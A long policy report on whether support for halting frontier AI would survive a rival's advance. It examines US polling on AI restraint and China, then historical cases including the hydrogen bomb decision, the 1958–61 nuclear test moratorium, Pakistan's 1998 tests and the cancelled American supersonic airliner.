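Support for restraint depends on what a poll asks people to weigh against it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports answers to a question that mentioned neither a rival nor a drawback. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes two surveys by the polling firm Change Research that did mention a drawback. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people the same question before and after they considered China becoming the world leader in AI.

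| Survey | What the pollster set against restraint | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | Nothing | 67% for a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks; 16% against |
| Change Research, 23–28 March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | American companies becoming less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | China possibly taking the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
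| America's New Majority Project, undated | Nothing at first, then China becoming the world leader | 66% for limits at first, then 50% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Possibly falling behind other countries | Split |

Only the Verasight question comes close to measuring support for a halt, and it was easy to agree with because it attributed the idea to "some experts", described the pause as temporary and did not mention what other countries would do. The Change Research questions were about ordinary regulation, so majority support for stricter rules does not imply that most voters want to stop.

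The America's New Majority Project survey gives the clearest measure of how mentioning China changes opinion on AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, while support for limits fell by 16 points, cutting its lead from 47 points to 17. The survey may overstate the argument's effect, since people who had just answered questions about a Chinese threat could guess why they were being asked the same question again. It may also understate the effect of a real shock, when people would hear the argument from politicians and the press for weeks.

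Distrust is another obstacle to a halt that depends on China's cooperation. In the same poll, 74 per cent of respondents, and 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI.

Surveys that ask only about leadership can make the public look keen to race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 per cent of 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that the race was a top priority, but it had not asked what people would sacrifice to win. In the Change Research survey of March 2025, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and most also wanted stricter rules at home.

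One poll suggests that a government could respond to a rival's advance with export controls and satisfy many worried voters without speeding up its own laboratories. In the June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 63 per cent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Republicans (73 per cent) were more likely to agree than Democrats (59 per cent).

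### Many voters already think China is ahead

A Sputnik moment depends on surprise, but most Americans did not firmly believe that the United States led China in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, about three weeks before K3 appeared. It found that 12 per cent thought the United States was more advanced in AI, 36 per cent thought China was, 18 per cent considered the two about equal and 33 per cent were unsure. Republicans were also more likely to put China ahead (30 per cent) than the United States (17 per cent).

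Many Americans already rated China's AI research highly in 2018. That year, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans to rate Chinese or American AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Of those who rated China, 52 per cent called its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 per cent of those who rated the United States.

Policymakers in Washington had believed that China was behind, so K3 contradicted their expectations far more than the public's. This may help explain why talk of a Sputnik moment came mostly from politicians, investors and commentators. But people who told pollsters that China was ahead may have been guessing, and a vivid demonstration of China's lead could still alarm them.

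A minority of Americans, 43 per cent, told Pew that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over holding this view compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

Fewer Americans knew of DeepSeek after the R1 shock than had known of Sputnik. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2502037* (2025), a February 2025 survey of 2,076 people for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 40 per cent had heard of ChatGPT but not of DeepSeek. So at most about 60 per cent knew of DeepSeek in the weeks after Nvidia's record fall, whereas about 95 per cent of Americans had known of Sputnik. The public might have reacted differently to R1 if more people had heard of it.

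### What a daily survey could detect

Most polls are run too rarely to show the effect of a single event. Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed 11 American adults every day since 18 April 2024, paying for the survey himself. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026) covers 8,551 respondents up to 31 May 2026. They rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which Jones scored from −3 to +3.

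Support averaged 0.99 in the first thirty days and 0.46 in the last thirty. Jones fitted two straight lines to the series and found that support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 (with a standard error of 19 days), then fell by about 0.98 points a year. The market fall over R1 came 81 days before that turning point, more than four standard errors away, so R1 does not seem to be when opinion turned.

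The series covers the R1 shock, but Jones did not design it to test one. A Sputnik moment should make people keener on developing AI, so the natural check is to compare the thirty days before 27 January 2025 with the thirty days after. That gives about 330 people in each group. The smallest difference that would stand out from chance, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is:

smallest detectable jump = 1.96 × s × √(2/n)

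Here n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Jones does not report s, but the margin of error in his comparison of men and women implies that it is about 1.6 to 1.7. If s is 1.7 and n is 330, the smallest detectable jump is 0.26 points.

A jump of 0.26 points is large, about half of the whole drop between the first month and the last. Even a real jump of exactly that size would be detected only about half the time, and it would have to be about 0.37 points to have a four-in-five chance of detection. If 60 per cent of respondents had heard of DeepSeek and only they reacted, they would have to move by an average of 0.43 points to shift the overall figure by 0.26. R1 could have changed many people's minds a little, or a few people's minds a lot, without a detectable change in the overall figure.

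Jones's published margins of error make the series look more precise than it is. He gives the first thirty-day average a margin of about 0.05 points either way, but with 330 people and answers this varied, it should be about 0.18.

Extending the window to ninety days on each side would lower the smallest detectable jump to 0.15 points. But since April 2025 support has been falling fast enough to change the average by about 0.24 points over ninety days, even without a shock. Anyone using the series to study K3 would have to subtract that trend and separate K3's effect from that of the OpenAI accident. Jones publishes the answers daily and plans to continue the survey until at least June 2027, so other researchers can attempt this analysis.

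The long decline in support for developing AI is more informative than any single month. Support fell for over a year while Chinese models kept improving, so steady foreign progress was not enough to make Americans keener on the technology. This does not mean they wanted to fall behind, since someone can dislike AI and still want the United States to have the best AI.

Jones also found a growing gap between the parties. Since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats have. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the government. If he is right, some opposition to a halt would depend on which party proposed it.

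His respondents also come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They only roughly resemble the adult population, which matters more for estimating the level of support than for estimating changes over time.

### Experiments with race messages

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who reads a message, so a difference in answers between groups can be put down to the message. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, included one about an AI arms race between the United States and China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter that describes it, explains that every respondent first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

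- A senior national security official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their ratings of the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

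The nationalist article, which called for racing, changed answers very little, while the article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This difference looks encouraging for restraint, but Hawking's warning also had little effect, and it is unclear why Musk's did more.

The nationalist result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even the people who saw no article had just read that a race was beginning, so the experiment could measure only the effect of further arguments. That first mention of a race may already have moved everyone. The questions were also about military spending, and in 2018 nobody was asking voters to support a halt on frontier AI.

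Newer experiments have mostly tested other messages. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Narratives about AI changed people's policy preferences but made them less inclined to mobilise. None of the narratives was about an international race, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a change of opinion leads to political pressure.

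The closest thing to evidence from just after a shock comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which people reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first took place on 28 July, twelve days after K3's release, and the last on 20 August. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China gaining control of chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if America alone regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

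Engagious also changed its script between the two rounds. In July it cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. In August it instead described the accident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of, and both conservatives and liberals found catastrophic risk much more plausible. But the groups were small, other parts of the script changed too, and Engagious was looking for arguments that would win support for safety rules. The sessions can help show how people reason, but not how common that reasoning is.

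### Do voters' views reach policy?

By autumn 2026 President Trump was opposing an AI slowdown that most of the public appeared to want. AP-NORC found that 31 per cent of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67 per cent disapproved. In an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters said that neither his administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). Zapler's *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (2026) listed AI, tariffs and the Iran war as issues on which Trump had gone against public opinion.

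It was not obvious that this would lose him votes. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. The Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll that month, Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. Neither party was the clear choice for voters who wanted a slower pace. Data centres became an issue in some major races, but opposing a data centre near one's home is different from wanting a limit on frontier AI.

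Companies can apply pressure more directly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to Trump at the start of his second term. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. A firm like Wang's can spend years making its case to the few people who decide, while most voters think about AI policy only occasionally.

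Security officials can act without winning a vote. After K3, the treasury secretary could threaten Chinese companies with trade restrictions on the government's own authority. Officials also control information that the public lacks, as Eisenhower did with the U-2 photographs. Such information can favour restraint as well as racing. Government testers published results showing that K3 was well behind in hacking, which gave advocates of restraint an answer to the claim that China had caught up.

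The public has had more success when powerful officials agreed with it, as in the Senate's 99–1 vote against suspending state AI laws. State attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the suspension, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The article also cites a poll in which most Americans wanted regulation, but it does not establish what motivated the senators. The governors had their own powers to defend and probably mattered more than the polls. In autumn 2026, by contrast, the president and the House speaker opposed pacing, and no law passed even though a majority of the public worried about AI's speed.

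This makes pressure from elites the more immediate threat to a halt. A leader maintaining a halt would hear from companies and members of Congress on the day of a shock, before pollsters had asked the public. In 1957, officials acted on the mistaken belief that most voters were alarmed. Good polling after a shock could correct a similar mistake, but only if leaders waited for it.

### Opinions before and after a shock

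Voters who support AI restraint in calm times may change their minds when a rival's advance frightens them. The best guide to whether they would is why they support restraint. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a national US survey from 2023 and found that people who saw AI as riskier, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning some of it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, also found that perceived risk increased support for regulation, but found no effect of trust in government.

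Perceived risk is therefore the more dependable basis, and a rival's advance does not obviously reduce it. People may even see a powerful Chinese model as an additional danger. But the advance also gives them a second thing to fear, and the Politico poll suggests that many people would then hesitate.

The same seven-country study found that support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This is weak evidence that the Chinese public is not eager to race. It is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do, because Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out and may be careful about what they tell a survey.

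The autumn polls cannot isolate a reaction to K3, because by September Americans had also had time to hear about the OpenAI accident and Amodei's call for pacing, both reasons for caution. Change Research conducted its survey in March 2025, two months after R1, when attention had already faded. To measure the effect of a shock, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same questions shortly before and after it.

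Researchers could get some evidence sooner from a survey experiment. They could tell all respondents that the United States and China had agreed to stop at a certain level of AI, tell a random half that a Chinese laboratory had passed it, and then ask everyone whether the United States should keep to that limit. Varying the size of China's lead, and whether Beijing had approved the breach, would show which kind of advance people found hardest to accept. But respondents would be answering in private, without weeks of headlines or pressure from a party leader.

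## When has a rival's advance ended restraint?

In three well-known nuclear cases, a country gave up restraint soon after a rival's advance. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue five months after the first Soviet atomic test. President Kennedy resumed underground nuclear tests two weeks after the Soviet Union broke a shared moratorium in 1961. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons about two weeks after India did in May 1998. In both American cases, influential officials already wanted to go ahead, so the rival's move probably affected the timing more than the outcome. In Pakistan, India's tests probably decided the outcome as well.

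### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The restraint in this case was only a proposal. Since the war, American physicists had been working slowly on the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They expected it to release up to a thousand times as much energy as an ordinary atomic bomb.

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, shocked the United States. According to *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021), Truman first wanted to keep the news secret to avoid panic. His advisers persuaded him that Moscow would probably announce the test soon and that America would look calmer if it spoke first. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

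The test prompted demands both to speed up work on the Super and to stop it. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted a crash programme, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, which had supported slow work on the Super since 1947. At the end of October, all eight committee members present opposed the crash programme and hoped that nobody would build the weapon.

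Some of the committee's reasons were practical. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that nobody could find out whether a design worked without building and exploding one, though the members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. The Super would also need tritium, a form of hydrogen, and making it would use reactors that could otherwise produce material for atomic bombs.

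Lee DuBridge, a committee member, later worked out what the military would gain. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area:

1000^(2/3) = 100

DuBridge thought about thirty atomic bombs could do the same job as one Super against any realistic target. One Super would use the material and reactor time needed to make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

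The committee's main objection was moral. No army could confine such a bomb to military targets, and six members warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. If the Soviets built one anyway, they argued, America could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite all nations to join it in a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test without inspectors.

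*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) identifies a gap in this advice. Fermi and Rabi implied that America would need the Super if the Soviets built one, while the majority implied that it would not, and neither side explained why. Strauss pressed this point with Henry Smyth, an AEC commissioner who opposed the bomb. He asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether America could afford to be without one, and Smyth wrote, "I don't know."

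The AEC voted 3–2 against the bomb in November, but the bomb's supporters lobbied harder than its opponents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable". McMahon saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

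All this was secret until 1 November, when Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, arguing for tighter secrecy in a television debate, revealed that scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Hardly anyone noticed until The Washington Post put the story on its front page on 18 November. Truman was "mad as hops", according to the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, and he forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public. The ban silenced the bomb's best-informed opponents while public pressure was growing, though members of Congress and outside scientists could still talk.

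In January 1950 McMahon warned Truman that a Democrat on his committee was threatening to speak out in Congress unless the president approved the bomb. On 31 January, three months after the advisory committee's report, Truman met his advisers for seven minutes and approved the bomb. Lilienthal argued against the decision. By his account, Truman replied that people were now so excited that he "really hasn't any alternative but to go ahead". Truman announced the decision in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) and promised to continue the work until the world had a satisfactory plan for controlling atomic energy.

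Historians disagree about how much the pressure mattered. Wellerstein thinks Johnson's disclosure probably forced Truman to decide. Galison and Bernstein call the decision "virtually inevitable", but they count Truman's worry about Congress and the public among the reasons. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* notes that Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military, yet seems to have had little real doubt. He would probably have approved the bomb even without a public outcry, because the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Acheson all favoured it. But he might have decided later and more quietly, which would have left time to approach Moscow first.

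Many Americans would have liked him to do that. In a Gallup poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent supported making the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, but about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a doctoral thesis on polls and arms control, describes a dramatic shift afterwards, with support for trying again to reach an agreement rising from 49 to 69 per cent. However, the earlier question was about seeking an agreement "before we try to make a Hydrogen bomb", and the pollsters dropped that condition from the later one. Someone who wanted both the bomb and an agreement could have said no the first time and yes the second.

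The exposure of Klaus Fuchs came too late to explain the January decision. Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. Truman learned of this on 1 February, the day after he approved the bomb. Galison and Bernstein found no evidence from the time to support accounts that his advisers already knew. The affair did help push Truman to go further on 10 March, when he secretly ordered preparations for producing hydrogen bombs before anyone knew whether one would work.

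By that autumn, calculations suggested that the existing design would probably fail. Several leading physicists had also refused to join the project. Hans Bethe held out through the Soviet test, Truman's decision and the Fuchs affair, but reluctantly agreed to help when the Korean War began, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. Even in hindsight, the physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition had been basically correct.

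### The test moratorium, 1958–61

The test moratorium was an existing restraint, though a loose one. In August 1958, with his science advisers' support, Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks in Geneva, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States and Britain stopped on 31 October. The Soviets tested for a few more days before stopping. No treaty bound the three countries, and the pause covered only explosions, so their laboratories could keep designing weapons.

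The terms soon loosened. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the pause to the end of the year, and Moscow said it would not test until another country did, Time reported. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower then announced that the United States would be free to resume testing after 31 December but would give notice first. The pause lasted another twenty months without agreed terms.

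Pressure to resume testing had been building in Washington since early in the moratorium. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted to develop new warheads, and *Time* reported that a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile had been delayed. There was also a dispute about whether cheating could be detected. In 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). New American data then suggested that instruments could not reliably tell blasts below about 20 kilotons from earthquakes. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), this was a mistake, but it gave critics a strong argument for several years.

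Eisenhower's officials planned to move quietly towards testing in 1960 if the talks made no progress. Instead, the negotiators came close to a partial agreement that spring. In May, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of completing the agreement at a summit in Paris. The talks in Geneva continued.

Kennedy took office in January 1961 and faced even greater pressure to resume testing. That summer his defence secretary, McNamara, wrote that it was time to consider a decision (*Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*). An American official in Moscow assumed in *Telegram 356 from Moscow, July 31* that Washington would at some stage resume testing or at least free itself from the moratorium. On 8 August the White House asked the AEC for a standby plan for tests, according to a document list in the Office of the Historian's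 *August 1961*.

The public, too, already favoured testing when the Soviets broke the moratorium. Graham reviewed polls from 1945 to 1963 and found only one, from March 1960, in which most people opposed American atmospheric tests. By the first half of 1961, most wanted to resume testing. The public also strongly supported a negotiated ban that would bind the Soviets too, but many did not want to keep an open-ended pause without a treaty.

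The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also under pressure from his military. Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, thought the Soviets had probably been preparing the tests since the spring, while the Geneva talks continued. His assessment appears in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

Kennedy's government did not claim that it needed to test at once. *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (Kennedy, 1961) called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail" and expressed full confidence in the American stockpile. Edward Murrow, director of the US Information Agency, saw an advantage in waiting because foreign opinion was turning against Moscow. "Time continues to work for us," he wrote in *Memorandum From the Director of the United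 States Information Agency*. On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests. Two days later Kennedy ordered underground tests, and the first took place on 15 September. He pointed out that the Soviets had already carried out at least ten tests and that the American one produced no fallout.

A poll taken after this first test found 89 per cent approval. Graham cites the figure as an example of public opinion dominating policy, but the survey apparently covered only Minnesota, and Kennedy had already made his decision. Opinion on atmospheric testing changed more slowly. In November 1961 more people opposed it than supported it, but by March 1962 a clear majority were in favour. Kennedy began atmospheric tests in April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium.

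Kennedy would probably have resumed some testing without the Soviet break, but perhaps months later and only underground. His government was already preparing to test, but that does not prove he would have gone ahead, since Eisenhower's officials had also planned to resume and never did. By breaking the moratorium first, Moscow spared the United States much of the diplomatic damage of resuming. In April 1962 a State Department official reported that friendly governments understood the new American tests partly because the Soviets had tested first (Battle, in *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*).

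### From collapse to a partial treaty

The effort to restrain testing continued after the collapse. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries tested more than 200 weapons, which added to public fear of fallout. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war and gave both leaders another reason to seek an agreement.

The United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on inspections for a complete nuclear test ban. American negotiators had once asked for 20 inspections a year and later treated eight to ten as enough. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

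The solution was to leave out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Each side could monitor the atmosphere, the sea and space without sending inspectors into the other's territory. Khrushchev had rejected a partial ban until late spring 1963, but changed course after secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The Joint Chiefs accepted it on condition that underground testing continued and the government improved its monitoring.

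The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the development of nuclear weapons, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. Graham thinks Kennedy missed an opportunity, because he had already chosen the limited version when he learned how strongly Americans supported a ban with the Soviets. Graham may overestimate what public support could have achieved. It could have helped Kennedy in the Senate, but it would not have persuaded Khrushchev to admit more inspectors.

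### Pakistan, 1998

Pakistan had probably been able to build a nuclear weapon since the 1980s, but it had never tested one. It had made no binding promise to maintain this restraint. It had signed neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, nor the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. It said it would sign if India did.

India carried out nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, its first since 1974. Over the next two weeks, Pakistan's government faced domestic pressure to test and foreign incentives not to. President Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif several times and sent his deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, to Islamabad. The Americans offered economic aid and the release of F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for but never received. They also warned that American law would require heavy sanctions if Pakistan tested.

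Washington had withheld the aircraft since 1990 over Pakistan's nuclear programme, so Pakistanis had reason to doubt that Congress would deliver the rest of the offer. The leading industrial countries met in Britain that week and condemned India but did not agree on joint sanctions, which suggested that the punishment for testing might be bearable.

Inside Pakistan, religious parties demonstrated for a test, and the opposition leader, Benazir Bhutto, threw her bangles into a crowd to mock Sharif as timid. On 18 May India's home minister, L. K. Advani, warned Pakistan that the Indian tests had changed the strategic situation in Kashmir, the region that both countries claim. His warning made restraint look dangerous as well as humiliating. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and another on 30 May.

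Sharif might have tested without the demonstrations, since the army and much of the government saw a military reason to match India. Talbott later recalled Sharif warning that if he held back, the Americans would next be dealing with a fundamentalist. His warning fits the theory that leaders fear blame for falling behind, but Sharif was bargaining with Washington at the time and had an incentive to exaggerate his political danger. It seems clearer that Pakistan would not have tested that month if India had not. Pakistan had held back for years, and its economy was fragile enough that sanctions were a serious threat. On the day of the first tests, the government froze foreign-currency bank accounts to stop withdrawals.

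### A broken promise or an outsider's progress

A rival can undermine restraint by breaking a shared commitment, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, or by advancing without ever having joined one, as India did in 1998. Restraint collapsed in three cases, but the moratorium and the 1963 treaty also survived nuclear tests by countries that had not joined them.

| Event | Had the country joined the restraint? | What happened to the restraint |
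|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | No | Truman rejected the proposal to renounce the hydrogen bomb |
| First French test, February 1960 | No | The moratorium continued for another 18 months |
| Soviet tests from September 1961 | Yes | The United States resumed underground tests in two weeks |
| First Chinese test, October 1964 | No | The 1963 treaty survived |
| Indian tests, May 1998 | No | Pakistan tested about two weeks later |

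A breach gives the other side an immediate justification for ending its own restraint. Kennedy, in *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, blamed Moscow's "unilateral decision" for ending the moratorium and said America now had to decide what its own interests required. A breach also suggests that the rival used the agreement to prepare in secret, which makes a replacement harder to negotiate. But the blame for a breach falls on the country that broke its promise, and the same governments still reached a narrower agreement in 1963.

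A country outside an agreement breaks no promise by advancing. Members can expect this and plan for it, but opponents can argue from the first day that the agreement restrains only those who accept it. Whether the restraint survives seems to depend heavily on how threatening the outsider is. France in 1960 and China in 1964 were far behind the superpowers, and under the 1963 treaty the superpowers could keep improving their weapons by testing underground. In 1949 and 1998 the outsider was the main rival of the country showing restraint, and its test erased an important advantage or gave the rival a new one. But even a weak outsider can provide a pretext. Moscow saw France as a rival's ally and cited French tests as one excuse for breaking the moratorium.

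The first challenge to a coalition that halted frontier AI would probably be progress by an outsider. Amodei's plan for pacing starts with companies in democratic countries, and by early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed on any limit to AI capability. A halt by America and its allies alone would leave Chinese laboratories free to advance. Because those laboratories are near the frontier, the closer comparisons are 1949 and 1998. If China joined the halt, most remaining outsiders would be much further behind, and the greater danger would be a secret or open breach by the United States or China.

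### Why famous collapses mislead

Like Sputnik, these cases are famous for what followed, so they cannot show how often a rival's advance ends restraint. Three collapses would mean that restraint rarely survives if there were only four similar shocks, but that it usually survives if there were thirty. Researchers would also have to count the shocks after which restraint held, including those that led to no dramatic decision.

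Cases where restraint held are easy to overlook. Eisenhower's administration planned to move towards nuclear testing in 1960. France exploded its first bomb that February, and the chance of an agreement at the Paris summit disappeared in May. The United States still did not test that year, and few histories treat that decision as an event.

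## When has restraint survived a rival's advance?

Restraint has survived a rival's advance in at least four well-documented cases. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although Soviet and Anglo-French rivals had already flown. The United States did not resume making biological weapons after learning that the Soviet Union had built them in secret. South Korea still has no nuclear weapons, two decades after North Korea's first test. After a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, governments and scientists tightened their limits rather than racing to catch up.

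In all four cases, leaders could meet the underlying need another way, such as with ordinary jets or an ally's protection. Frontier AI has few of the features that seem to have helped restraint survive.

### The search for technologies that nobody built

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, many of which once looked inevitable. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, lists similar cases, including geoengineering, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A, which American regulators kept out of human trials for decades.

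Some cases on such lists are not examples of restraint. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, but poor batteries explain this at least as well as any social choice. Grace herself acknowledged that countries may have given up some weapons because they were not useful. If nobody badly wanted a technology, its absence is weak evidence of what happens when people badly want one.

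Other critics doubt that societies have much choice. In 2025, Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called *The future of AI is already written*. Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. Mechanize would profit from the automation it calls inevitable, but that doesn't show its argument is wrong.

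The lists refute the claim that nobody ever resists a valuable technology. They are much less useful for judging whether restraint survives a Sputnik moment, because in most of the cases listed, no rival had visibly succeeded with the technology. A rival had in the four cases below, though its success was more visible or threatening in some than in others.

### The supersonic airliner

The American supersonic airliner program began as a response to Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build together. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists in politics, Washington took their plan more seriously once Pan American World Airways acquired options on six of the aircraft. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the government would fund an American rival to maintain the country's lead in long-range aircraft.

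The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, on 31 December 1968, and Concorde followed in March 1969. That September, in *Remarks Announcing Decision To Continue Development of the Supersonic Transport*, Nixon (1969) asked whether people would be flying "in American supersonic transports or in the transports of other nations". He promised to keep the lead he said America had held in air transport for fifty years.

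Opponents wanted Congress to stop paying for the aircraft, and nobody proposed to ban it. Without that money the project would end, because its builders would not finance it alone. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52–41 against further money, while the House remained in favour. A compromise kept the work going until the end of March.

Supporters then organised one of the most intensive lobbying campaigns in years. They argued that American prestige, dominance of civil aviation and jobs in an aerospace industry already in recession were at stake, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. Time's *Showdown on the SST* reported that the economic and nationalistic pressure "seemed irresistible". On 18 March 1971 the House nevertheless voted 218–204 against the money, and confirmed its decision 215–204 on a roll call.

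Nixon lobbied hard to save the project in the Senate. According to Time's *How the SST Died*, he wrote to Margaret Chase Smith, an undecided Republican from Maine, that he was "pleased" to cancel the closure of a naval shipyard on the state's border with New Hampshire. She showed the letter to reporters. Clinton Anderson, a Democrat who had supported the aircraft, voted against it and said his mail had run heavily against it. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the funds, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. In *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971), Nixon called the vote a severe blow to American leadership in aerospace.

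The House tried to reverse this restraint on 12 May, voting 201–195 to revive the project, according to Voteview. Boeing then warned that restarting would cost at least $500 million more. A week later the Senate voted 58–37 to remove the $85.3 million in revived funding, Voteview shows.

Historians give different reasons for the defeat. *The Great Boomdoggle* credits the campaign against sonic booms, the shock waves that supersonic aircraft produce. In 1964 the government had flown jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test the public's tolerance of the booms, and thousands of residents complained. Opponents also warned of damage to the upper atmosphere and more skin cancer. But according to HistoryNet, the Senate mostly debated whether the aircraft made economic sense, and leading economists had called it a folly. The two accounts are compatible, since the campaign made the project controversial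 and the project's poor finances gave legislators a respectable reason to vote against it.

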